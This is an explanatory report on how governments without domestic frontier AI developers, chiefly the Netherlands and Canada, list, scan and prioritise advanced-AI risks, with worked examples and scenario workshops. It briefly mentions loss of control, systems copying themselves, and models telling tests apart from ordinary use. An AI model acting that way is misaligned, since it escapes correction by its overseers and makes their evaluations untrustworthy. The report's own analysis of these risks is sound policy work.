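# How countries without frontier AI developers assess and prioritise the risks of advanced AI

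## Why risk assessment differs in a country with no frontier AI developer

Governments compare national threats, such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, by judging how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Advanced AI is a recent addition to these comparisons. The term covers today's most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write text, program and operate a computer, among many other tasks, and the more capable systems that experts expect to follow.

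Most governments have to assess the risks of advanced AI systems developed in other countries. A small number of companies, nearly all of them in two countries, build the most capable systems, test them and decide who may use them. An official in Canberra or The Hague can use a released model like any other customer, but usually lacks technical access, which means being able to examine a model before release, run it with its safeguards off, or read the developer's internal test results. Risk assessment in a country with no frontier developer therefore uses the same methods but lacks some of the inputs.

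### Which countries are meant

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The leading ones are in the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capability index, found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Newer scores show a similar gap. Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scored 153.2 in a later Epoch AI table, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro the previous November. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* shows the two countries closer together, with American and Chinese models trading the lead several times since early 2025 and the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

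No third country is part of that dispute. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs models through a common set of tests, ranked Claude Opus 5 from the American company Anthropic first, with 63 points. The two best models from outside the United States and China were both South Korean, with 47 and 42 points, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Every French or Canadian model on the index therefore scored 42 or lower. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so the 26.0 points that Raschka lists for France's Mistral Large 4 on version 5.0 of the index can't be compared with the Korean 47. Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else.

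Outside the two leading countries, having a frontier developer is a matter of degree. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes Cohere as a serious competitor for business customers. Canadian officials can ask Cohere's engineers how a large model is built, but those engineers can't tell them about an unreleased model at OpenAI. The United Kingdom is the hardest to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, and Epoch AI lists its models under both countries. Britain also tests models itself through its AI Security Institute, which few other states can do in any depth.

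This section concerns countries whose governments must plan for frontier models that no domestic company has trained. Australia is a clear case, and a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* noted its absence from frontier development. The Netherlands, Germany, Singapore and India are also clear cases. Canada belongs in this group, though it is closer to borderline.

### The parts of a risk

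Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into hospital computers and lock the patient records until the hospital pays. Risk assessors would split this scenario into parts.

The hazard is the source of harm, here the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws when used by people who want money. Likelihood is the chance of such an attack within a set period, say a year. Exposure is the number of hospitals running flawed software that attackers can reach. Vulnerability is how badly a hospital suffers once attackers are in, which depends on things like working backups and whether staff can carry on with paper records. Severity is the total harm if the attack happens, and it depends on the strength of the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability.

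In a hypothetical example, 40 of a country's 100 hospitals run the flawed software, and half of those have no usable backup. If an attack reaches all 40, each hospital without a backup loses ten days of normal work, so the severity is 40 × 0.5 × 10 = 200 hospital-days. If the likelihood of such an attack is 10% a year, the expected loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20 hospital-days a year.

Now suppose nobody in the country can estimate the likelihood more precisely than between 1% and 30%, because it depends on models that foreign companies build and control. The expected loss is then anywhere from 2 to 60 hospital-days, and officials cannot tell whether the risk deserves more money than flooding does. But they can halve the expected loss at every point in that range by giving backups to ten of the 20 unprotected hospitals, without knowing anything about the models.

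| Part of the risk | In the hospital example | What a government without a developer can observe | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model's skill at attacking software | Released models from the outside; very little before release | Little, and mostly through trade, alliances and market rules |
| Likelihood | The chance of an attack within a year | Past attacks; only guesses about new models | Some, through policing and by making attacks less profitable |
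| Exposure | Hospitals with flawed software within reach | A great deal, if someone collects the data | A great deal |
| Vulnerability | Missing backups, no paper routine | A great deal, if someone collects the data | A great deal |
| Severity | Total days of care lost | The domestic half of it | The domestic half of it |

The first row applies less strongly to open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run, test or alter the models. A government can therefore study them as closely as its staff are able to, but it cannot have them withdrawn if it finds problems.

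In August 2026 the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy answered questions from parliament about sudden losses of AI services. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026) wrote that operators of vital infrastructure know their own systems best and are responsible for planning for such a loss. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves knowledge of exposure spread across hundreds of separate organisations, and a ministry that wants a national picture still has to collect it from them.

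The domestic parts of the risk also change as the hazard changes. Aerdts expects AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first criminal use. A hospital that keeps patching its software by hand at last year's pace would then become more vulnerable.

### How the Dutch government describes its position

The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* (International AI Strategy), sent to parliament on 3 July 2026, describes in unusual detail what planning is like for a country without a frontier AI developer. In their covering letter, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) link the strategy to an analysis of AI-related threats that the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counter-terrorism coordinator completed in December 2024.

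According to the strategy, European companies, governments and research institutes rely to a large extent on technology from outside Europe, for both civil and military purposes. The Dutch government treats this dependence as a risk to the economy and to national security, but considers full independence neither feasible nor desirable. It sees the realistic course as reducing the dependencies that carry the most risk, spreading purchases over more suppliers, and investing in areas where the Netherlands is hard to replace.

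The Netherlands contributes to the AI supply chain mainly through chip-making, where Dutch companies such as ASML build machines that chip manufacturers need. The Dutch government calls the country's role in the supply chain indispensable and hopes it will bring economic and diplomatic advantages. In the summer of 2026, the country joined Pax Silica, an alliance of countries with a large part in AI and chips, partly to keep that leading role, according to the government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026).

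The Dutch government also wants to secure access to the most advanced AI models. The Dutch summary of its strategy states this aim explicitly, while the short English page, *International AI Strategy* (2026), mentions only the broader aim of "AI sovereignty". The government had a new reason to seek access after 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide following an American export control decision. Aerdts confirmed that the Dutch government had no advance notice and that Europe had no model of comparable quality. She judged the direct economic damage of losing a single model to be small, since good alternatives remained and Washington had since lifted the restrictions, but warned that a future decision could turn out differently.

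This episode shows that a risk assessor in a country without a developer has to consider both what a foreign model might do to the country and what happens when services that rely on the model lose access to it. It also shows a limit to the chip argument, because whatever bargaining power the Netherlands has through its chip industry did not bring it a warning in June.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the government weighs these dependencies. Aerdts declined to publish the government's analyses, for strategic and diplomatic reasons, and offered parliament a confidential briefing. On some points, officials have no better data than the public. When asked about Europe's share of the world's AI computing power, Aerdts said the figures came from a June 2025 Epoch AI article and that the government had no more recent source to confirm them.

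The strategy acknowledges that nobody can know all the future risks of AI today, and commits to continued monitoring, with a written report to parliament every two years. Two years is a long time between reports, given that a model can disappear from the market overnight.

### Four methods as steps of one process

To get from scattered signs to a decision, governments use four methods, roughly in this order.

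Horizon scanning means regularly collecting and sifting early signs of change that could become risks or opportunities. In the hospital example, a scanning team would watch for published test results of new models and for the first reports of criminals using them. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre does something similar by keeping in touch with organisations across the field to follow how AI affects attack and defence.

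In participatory foresight, officials, experts, companies, civil society or citizens help work out how such signs might develop. This usually produces a set of scenarios, each describing one possible future, which are used to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, drew on a May 2025 workshop with AI experts to develop three scenarios of how AI could affect national security.

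In expert elicitation, specialists give structured judgements, often probabilities, where data are lacking. The range of 1% to 30% in the hospital example is the kind of result it produces. A range that wide is disappointing but informative, because it shows officials how little anyone knows.

In a national risk assessment, a government compares threats to the country on a common scale, usually by likelihood and impact, so that an attack on hospitals can be compared with floods and pandemics. What counts as impact depends on which interests the state has decided to protect. The 2023 Dutch security strategy, on which Clingendael based its analysis, names six such interests, including territorial security, physical safety, and social and political stability.

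Foreign control of the models affects some of these steps more than others. Much of the scanning can use public material, and workshop participants can explore a scenario without settling whether a model is capable of it. Elicitation is affected more, because experts are often asked questions that can't be answered without technical access to the models.

### The shared list of risks and the evidence dilemma

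Few governments start their list from nothing. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew together the research on general-purpose AI with guidance from over 100 experts. Australia, Canada, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Singapore all nominated members of its advisory panel. The report sorts eight risks into three groups:

- Malicious use covers AI-generated content for crimes such as fraud and blackmail, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
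- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.
- Systemic risks come from widespread use and cover effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

This list is deliberately limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which were in the 2025 edition. The Dutch government cites the report for its own list, but adds changes in warfare and data centres' use of energy and land. The government's summary of the risks mentions unpredictable systems but does not name loss of control, and it leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

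The evidence behind the eight risks is uneven. Harm from AI-generated media is well documented, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early on thin evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave its people unprotected until the harm has occurred.

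Every government faces this dilemma, including the American one, but it is more severe for countries without a frontier developer. The company that builds a model gets the first evidence about it, and developers have incentives to withhold important information. Published syntheses arrive late. The 2026 report covers evidence from before December 2025, and six months after that the Dutch parliament was asking about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Better access would shorten the delay but not remove the dilemma, because pre-release tests predict real-world risk poorly and models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

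Evidence from abroad may also be a poor guide to local risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that the same risk can take different forms in different countries. Levels of use already differ widely, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A finding about overreliance on AI tools in high-use countries is therefore weak evidence about the present situation in low-use ones.

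How serious the dilemma is depends on which part of the risk a measure addresses. Backups for hospitals are useful whether attackers use the newest model, an old one or none at all, so a government can pay for them before it has clear evidence about AI. It is harder to act early on job losses, because a retraining programme has to target particular occupations and economists still disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the ones that AI replaces.

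## Drawing up the list of risks and scanning for new ones

A government can use the eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a first list. For a fuller one, it can start from a catalogue of what researchers think could go wrong with AI, or from what the state has decided to protect. These two approaches will produce noticeably different lists.

### Starting from a catalogue of AI risks

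*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database built to clear up confusion over terms. People who write about AI risk often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem, so two ministries can each have a list of AI risks without knowing whether the lists agree. The team extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and arranged them in a common scheme.

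The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts risks by cause (how, when and why a risk occurs) and by subject, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, such as "False or misleading information". Instead of reading all 1,725 entries, officials can go through the subdomains, ask whether each could cause harm in their country, and open the entries underneath only where they are unsure.

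The number of entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. Many frameworks describe the same risk, so the total mostly reflects how many frameworks the team has processed. The first version had over 700 entries, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. The December 2025 version added about 200 risk categories from nine more frameworks, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

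MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that in the first release, even the most thorough single framework left out about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. Some of those omissions are deliberate, since a framework for medical software, for example, has no reason to cover election interference. But a government that copies one framework should still expect gaps, and it will need to compare that framework with a second list to find them.

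The repository can also miss risks, because it includes only those that someone has already put in a framework. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) deals with harms that arise when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) affect one another. According to the paper, earlier literature had largely overlooked these harms. It identifies them by building scenarios, using diagrams of the agents in a system and of how a process spreads among them step by step, and works through cases in electricity grids and social welfare. Such scenarios don't show how likely a harm is, but they show that it is possible, which is enough to put it on a list.

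A catalogue also doesn't rank the 24 subdomains, though an international expert panel has since done so. And an official in The Hague can't learn from it which Dutch institutions a risk would affect.

### Starting from national interests

The best worked example of the second approach is *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence), a December 2024 report by the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counter-terrorism and security (NCTV). They examined how AI could damage each of the six interests in the Dutch security method.

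| National interest | What the services found |
|---|---|
| Territorial security, including digital networks | States build AI into weapons and military planning; attackers use it for phishing emails and malware |
| Physical safety | No substantial threat yet; possible later routes through robots, terrorists' use of military AI, and chemical or biological weapons |
| Economic security | Growing dependence on foreign technology companies and on the states behind them |
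| Ecological security | No hostile use; energy and water use that is hard to quantify because companies share few figures |
| Social and political stability | Disinformation, extremist propaganda and discriminatory decisions |
| International legal order | A technology race, mainly between the United States and China |

They judged overall that AI very likely strengthens existing threats, but did not estimate how large a threat AI is. They explain in an annex that they borrowed the six interests to organise the material and did not score anything.

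The economic row shows the strength of this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not include dependence on a foreign supplier among its eight risks, since it is a risk only to countries that have one. The Dutch services warned that suppliers could gain enough leverage to harm the economy if the government refused their demands. The government could, for instance, find it harder to insist on strict protection of personal data. The services foresaw the dependence 18 months before the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but their example of a state that could exploit it was China.

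### One risk through both lists

False information is on both lists, so it makes a fair comparison.

An official who starts from the catalogue finds the subdomain "False or misleading information" and can then use the sorting by cause to consider why the falsehood arises. The list should include both a foreign state that may be spreading falsehoods on purpose and a chatbot that may give a pensioner the wrong deadline for a benefit claim without anyone intending harm. The catalogue does not show who is targeting the Netherlands or whether those attempts succeed.

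AIVD, MIVD and NCTV handle those points much better. They define disinformation as untrue or misleading information made and spread deliberately, for money or to do harm, and they name the people doing it. In July 2024, the two intelligence services and the national police helped disrupt a Russian campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X. Jihadist organisations and right-wing extremists circulate manuals for generative AI. The services think AI has probably increased the volume and reach of extremist material but doubt that more people radicalise as a result, a judgement that no international catalogue could supply.

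The services, however, say little about cases like the pensioner's. Their background chapter explains that chatbots make things up, but treats this as a technical shortcoming. The chapter on threats concentrates on people with bad intentions, apart from a short passage on discriminatory decisions, and only the conclusion returns to badly functioning systems, in general terms. One wrong deadline isn't a matter of national security, but it might become one if a benefits agency gave the same wrong deadline to several hundred thousand people. The Dutch method has a criterion for this, disruption of daily life.

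The services give loss of control even less space, a single paragraph in their closing outlook. They note that some experts fear it, that no AI system at the time could survive and copy itself without help, and that newer models could already perform some of the relevant tasks. They call the idea contested and describe the chance that it will affect national security as "zeer gering" (very small), without giving a percentage.

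The cause is the services' premise, stated at the start of their threat chapter, that the technology is no threat in itself and the danger lies in how people use it. Under that premise, the services have no one to investigate when a system acts outside human control. The six interests are not the cause, since they readily cover floods, which have no intentions either.

Officials can combine the two lists in a grid, with the 24 subdomains down the side and the six interests across the top, and ask for each of the 144 cells whether the risk could plausibly damage the interest. At two minutes a cell, this takes about five hours. They should then read down each column and ask what else could damage that interest, because this is how foreign dependence comes up. Recording why a cell is empty helps a later team see when the reason no longer holds.

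A ministry can also check its list against other governments' documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that researchers have mapped over 1,000 AI governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of risks. A ministry can use such a map to see which risks appear in laws and policies elsewhere, though the risks that governments have paid attention to are not always the most serious.

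### How the Dutch national risk analysis selects its themes

A list of AI risks has little effect unless it becomes part of the national risk assessment, and the people who run that assessment have their own way of choosing what to include.

Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) is the Dutch government-wide risk analysis. The network has a core of seven organisations, including the public health institute, Clingendael and both intelligence services, and a wider group of universities, companies and public bodies. To select threats, the analysts studied existing analyses, asked experts in the wider group, and reviewed recent disasters and crises. They grouped the threats into nine themes and 32 categories, and illustrated these with more than 60 scenarios, which experts then scored.

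AI is not among the themes or the categories. This is not very surprising, since the document was published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, but the selection method would have made it hard to include AI anyway. All three sources favour threats that someone has already analysed or that have already caused a crisis. AI can be included only under existing categories, such as cybercrime, foreign influence or undesirable strategic dependencies. These suit the risks that the intelligence services describe as strengthened versions of old threats, but leave no place for new kinds of risk.

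The network does have two other categories for bringing in risks. "Dormant threats" are developments that do little damage now but could seriously harm national security in ten to 20 years. Some are slow trends, and others are strings of small events that look harmless individually. They tend to build up unnoticed and pass a tipping point, after which they are very hard to reverse. "Wild cards" are scenarios that people can conceive of but find hard to picture, with very uncertain consequences and probably a high impact.

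Both descriptions fit AI well. Dependence on foreign models resembles a dormant threat, because each purchase is reasonable but their combined effect becomes hard to undo. Loss of control would be a typical wild card. But Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid describes dormant threats and wild cards only in words, without scoring their likelihood or impact. They therefore cannot be compared with the scored scenarios, and a minister will not find them in the ranking.

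The time limits also leave a gap. Experts judge the likelihood of an ordinary scenario over five years, while a dormant threat is one that matters after ten to 20 years. An AI risk that officials expect in about seven years fits neither definition, and quite a few of the serious AI risks may be five to ten years away.

### Horizon scanning step by step

Horizon scanning is supposed to keep the list of risks up to date between two full risk analyses. Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) scans for changes since 2022 and describes the procedure in enough detail to follow. It counts five steps, but the six below divide the same work slightly differently.

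1. The team chooses its sources. The Dutch teams read academic literature, reports from governments and international organisations, and news. They searched by threat theme and also by broad field (society, technology, ecology, economy and international politics), so that a new technology had a reader even if nobody had yet connected it with a threat.
2. They collect the signs. The Dutch analysts first listed every development mentioned in the 2022 analysis, because otherwise they could not have told a change from a repetition. A useful record of a sign is short: what happened, when, according to whom, and which entry on the risk list it touches.
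3. They filter. The Dutch teams kept developments that were new since early 2022, that had become better documented, or that had taken an unexpected turn. They stopped reading on 31 May 2024 and concentrated on what would matter up to 2029.
4. They interpret what is left. Specialists checked and added to the findings. All the teams then met and asked which developments in one theme affected another, before working out the consequences for the six interests.
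5. They hand the result over to people who can act on it. A steering group of the scan's future users met the analysts regularly, and the main report puts the strategic findings first instead of following the order of the research.
6. They review the scan itself. The network compared its approach with its scans of 2018, 2019 and 2020 and decided to pay more attention to consequences and connections. A stricter review would also count what earlier scans had caught, what they had missed and how often they had raised a false alarm.

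Filtering is the hardest step for AI because new models and test scores appear every week, and nearly all of them seem important. A workable test is whether a sign, if true, would change an entry on the list. In the hospital example from the previous section, a model scoring three points higher on a general programming test would not change the entry, but credible evidence that a model can break into common hospital software without an expert's help would change it the same day.

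The Dutch design has a weak point at the hand-over. The network stresses that the trend analysis is not a risk assessment and does not show how the 2022 scores for likelihood and impact should change. An alarming finding about AI can therefore go through all the steps without changing the national ranking.

### What the 2024 scan found about AI

The 2024 scan covers seven technology areas, including AI, space and quantum technology. The main concern in the AI section is that generative AI increases both the amount and the quality of disinformation. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid expected deepfakes that can hold a conversation and false messages tailored to each recipient, but it also expected detection tools to improve at the same time.

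On cyberattacks, the analysts wrote that AI could take over part of the search for software flaws and help less skilled attackers experiment. They attributed that help to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network judges the output of another. This technique is older than the language models that write code today. The mistake is small, but it shows that a team working from literature can adopt a framing engineers have already abandoned.

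The analysts gave most space to what they called the "predictability problem", which is that people cannot always foresee what an AI system will do. They gave three reasons: someone can manipulate the data that a system relies on, engineers often cannot explain how it reached a conclusion, and many systems cope badly with situations unlike those in their training. Their examples were military, such as a missile defence system that ignores an incoming threat.

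That is close to loss of control but falls short of it, because operators can switch off a missile defence system that malfunctions unpredictably. The AI section goes no further, although the robotics section mentions worries about keeping control of autonomous weapons. The analysts also noted that the Netherlands depends on foreign cloud companies for computing power, and that the United States and China largely determine how others use AI. Elsewhere in the scan, they wrote that AI might make information about dangerous pathogens easier to find, although money, laboratories and materials remain obstacles.

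This is a respectable list for a team working from public literature in the spring of 2024. It agrees on nearly every point with the intelligence services' analysis from seven months later. That agreement offers limited reassurance, because both services belong to the network's core, and the team and the services read much the same publications.

### Sources open to an outsider

The general literature lags behind the models, so a scanning team also needs sources closer to them. Without technical access, the team has to rely mainly on three such sources.

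| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and known risks | The earliest detailed account of a new model, often with results nobody else has | The developer chooses the tests and the wording, and seldom publishes before release |
| Public test reports from AI safety institutes and independent evaluators | A judgement by people who did not build the model | They cover few models, and often depend on the developer for access |
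| Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI | Evidence of what has happened outside the laboratory | Someone must notice the harm, connect it with AI and report it |

A system card is best read as a statement by an interested party. When a developer admits that its model can do something dangerous, the admission deserves weight because it runs against the developer's commercial interest. A statement that the developer found no danger deserves less weight, because it depends on how hard the developer looked.

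Incident databases are easy to over-interpret. A rise in reported fraud with AI-generated voices may mean that there is more fraud, or that banks have started asking victims about it. Compilers also find more incidents in the languages and countries whose news they read, so a country with few entries is not necessarily safe.

These sources have different enough weaknesses that they can be checked against one another. If a system card describes a new ability and an independent tester confirms it, the scanning team has good reason to change the list, even if no incidents have occurred yet. If only the system card mentions it, the team can mark the entry as provisional and ask the country's own cyber security centre and police what they are seeing. Those domestic reports are the only source that gives a country without a developer an advantage over everyone else.

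### AI agents as scanners

A small country may not have a specialist for each of 24 subdomains, and some researchers propose using AI systems where specialists are missing. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) describes such a method for complex social and environmental problems. It uses "expert agents", AI agents that each concentrate on one field. They reason in ordinary language, draw on recent information and generate scenarios of how a situation might develop. The paper proposes the method as a supplement to simulation models, which need formal equations and parameters.

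AI agents are attractive for risk scanning because they can read thousands of documents in languages that nobody in the ministry speaks, and they can run every night. They are also well suited to tedious tasks such as checking whether a new sign of risk is already in the catalogue under another name.

AI agents may not find new risks, however. A language model has learned from published text, so it probably misses the same kinds of risk as the catalogue and will be best at finding those that people have written about most. Ten agents that run on the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of ten people. A Dutch ministry that scans with an American model also relies on a foreign developer's product to judge the risks of that developer's products, and it could suddenly lose access.

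A ministry could test all this before relying on it. It would give the same brief to a group of agents and a group of human experts, mix their answers, and ask judges who do not know which group wrote each answer to mark the ones that are plausible, distinct and new. The judges should also count the worthless answers. Agents can list a hundred risks in a few minutes, but if 90 of them are worthless, experts will spend the time they were supposed to save on sorting through them.

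### How often to review the list

The faster AI models change, the sooner a list of their risks goes out of date. One measure of how fast they change is the growth in the length of tasks they can complete. METR, an American research organisation, measures task length by how long skilled people take, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The British AI Security Institute's later paper, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's figures for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

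With a doubling time of four months, task length grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. If the best model at the last review could handle a one-hour task, the best model a year later can handle a full working day's task, and the best model a year after that can handle more than a week and a half of work.

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
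| 89 days | 17 times | 295 times | about 5,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 times |

The spread in the last column shows how unreliable long extrapolations are. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, but at a four-month doubling time that amounts to less than six weeks of progress. A bigger problem is that METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit, so nobody can say with confidence whether the trend has continued since the spring. Danger also does not rise in proportion to task length, so a model that can work eight times as long does not cause eight times as many hospital attacks.

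Even so, reviews every two or three years are too infrequent even on the slowest estimate, in which task length doubles every seven months. The Dutch network published its full risk analyses in 2016, 2019 and 2022. At that rate, task length would grow 35-fold between two of those analyses, and 11-fold between two of the government's two-yearly AI reports to parliament. The intelligence analysis of December 2024 was a year and a half old when the government linked its AI strategy to it. On the four-month estimate, task length would have grown about 23-fold in that time.

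Officials can set the interval between reviews by deciding how much change they are willing to miss. If they accept at most one doubling, the interval equals the doubling time, which is three to seven months on the figures above. Accepting a fourfold increase would make the interval twice as long.

Repeating a full national risk analysis three times a year would be impractical. In early 2022, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid had just finished its expert sessions when Russia invaded Ukraine. The analysts recognised that the war affected the likelihood of several scenarios, but left them unchanged because experts would have had to validate and score any revisions. That was defensible because every reader knew about the war, but readers may not know about new developments in AI.

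It makes more sense to review some parts of the list more often than others. Much of what AIVD, MIVD and NCTV wrote in 2024 goes out of date slowly, such as the finding that Europe depends on a few foreign suppliers. Other conclusions depend on what AI models could not do at the time. The services cited a RAND study which found that language models could not then help make biological weapons, and they called loss of control very unlikely partly because no existing system was capable of it. Each conclusion of this kind needs an expiry date a few months ahead and a named official to recheck it.

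## Running a scenario workshop with officials, experts and other stakeholders

To plan for risks such as cyberattacks or dependence on foreign suppliers, officials need more than a list. They need to know how events might unfold in their own country, who would notice first and which existing plans would fail. A scenario workshop brings together people who each know part of the answer. The organisers set a question, choose participants, write a background paper and pick the main uncertainties. Either they or the participants then build the scenarios. The organisers then work out the consequences for the country, record disagreements and publish the results.

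Two workshops in the spring of 2025 followed these steps very differently. On 26 March, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with about 30 participants. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarised it in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). The Dutch institute Clingendael held its workshop in May, although a footnote in the resulting study gives the date as 8 April. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues wrote that study, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025), for the intelligence service AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure.

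### Setting the question

Organisers first decide how far ahead to look and what to leave out. The Canadian team chose 2030, and the Dutch team chose a period of three to five years. Both are close enough for today's officials to feel responsible for the outcome. The teams disagreed about how capable AI might become in that time.

Gomes and colleagues' scenarios excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as people across most tasks. The team wanted to extrapolate from current trends, and experts disagree strongly about whether AGI will arrive soon. Excluding AGI keeps the discussion close to problems that officials already recognise.

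Cass-Beggs and da Mota included both AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability in nearly all mental tasks. They argue that even if the chance of either within five years were only 5%, the consequences would be so large that a government without a plan would be irresponsible.

The 5% argument easily justifies a one-day workshop. It is a weaker reason for large spending, because it applies to every disaster that is large enough, and no government can prepare for all of them.

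The Dutch exclusion of AGI has its own drawbacks. Gomes and colleagues describe all recent breakthroughs as "narrow AI", trained for a narrowly specified domain, but this is a poor description of models that write software, translate and answer medical questions. Excluding AGI also left little room, even before the workshop began, to discuss loss of control. The Dutch intelligence services had given that risk one paragraph in their 2024 analysis, so two successive exercises involving the AIVD largely passed over it. A workshop that concentrates on current trends can avoid this by giving one group an extreme scenario.

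### Choosing the participants

CIGI and the Privy Council Office invited security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. Clingendael's participants came from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector. Officials know the existing plans and can change them, researchers can challenge technical claims, and companies know how their customers use AI. Companies also have products to sell, so it is wise to invite competing companies.

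Neither team mentions participants from hospitals, electricity companies, trade unions or local authorities, who would have to deal with much of the damage. This affects the results. The Canadian participants were very worried about mass job losses, but they made only general proposals for dealing with them, such as assessing the effects on the labour market and strengthening income support. Their security proposals were much more specific and included disconnecting critical networks from the internet.

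The Dutch study has a similar weakness. In one of its scenarios, hospitals have fully automated triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Gomes and colleagues recognise that a faulty system could endanger patients, but an emergency doctor could also have told them how long a department can cope without automated triage.

A consultation can reach organisations that would not send anyone to a day-long workshop. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, included a market consultation in its work on AI safety, alongside a scenario analysis, a study of AI safety institutes and an overview of Dutch initiatives.

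The Canadian workshop had thirty participants, and the appendix to its summary covers seven separate discussions. If each participant joined only one, there were about four people per discussion, and if they joined several, they had little time for each. A phrase like "several contributors" may therefore mean three people.

The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or where that person works. Without the rule, intelligence officials would probably not have speculated about a Chinese superintelligence. However, readers can't tell whether a warning about regulation came from a civil servant or from a company that would have to comply with it. Organisers could ask participants in advance for permission to label remarks by broad group, such as "official" or "industry".

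### The background paper and the key uncertainties

Participants need a common starting point, so organisers usually send them a paper beforehand. The organisers mainly have to decide how far to develop the scenarios in that paper. A short paper on the state of AI leaves participants free to develop their own scenarios, but doing so takes up much of the day. Ready-made scenarios save time, but participants then spend the day commenting on someone else's ideas.

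Both teams came with scenarios largely prepared. CIGI's background paper described the uncertainties, the scenarios and their implications. Clingendael reports that it showed participants a diagram with four possible futures. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues consider participation in the creative work essential for changing how people think and making them feel that the results are theirs. They designed and tested a workshop in which generative AI helps participants take a larger part in creating scenarios.

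Organisers who prefer ready-made scenarios can still ask participants to write down their main uncertainties before reading the paper. If half the participants name something the paper leaves out, the organisers can add it.

A good key uncertainty has a large effect on the country, and its outcome is really in doubt. It should also be fairly independent of the others, or many of the combinations will make no sense. The Canadian team used three:

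- **Capability gain** is how quickly AI improves. The team described five trajectories up to 2030. AI could stall near today's level, reach a plateau after some progress, continue to develop fast, accelerate to AGI, or grow exponentially to superintelligence. In the two fastest cases, AI systems take over more and more of the research that improves AI.
- **Controllability** is whether people can reliably make AI systems do what they intend. The team used only two values, high and low.
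- **The number of actors** at the frontier could be many (ten or more companies with similar models), two, or one with an unassailable lead.

This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. A fourth uncertainty with three values would have raised that to 90, so the team left out several others it considered important, such as how quickly businesses adopt AI and whether civil servants understand it.

The Dutch team got four combinations from two main uncertainties. The first was whether the Netherlands and other EU countries have access to the latest AI. The second was how large a role AI comes to play in daily life, which depends partly on whether AI agents perform as their makers promise. The team treated the availability of open models as an additional dimension.

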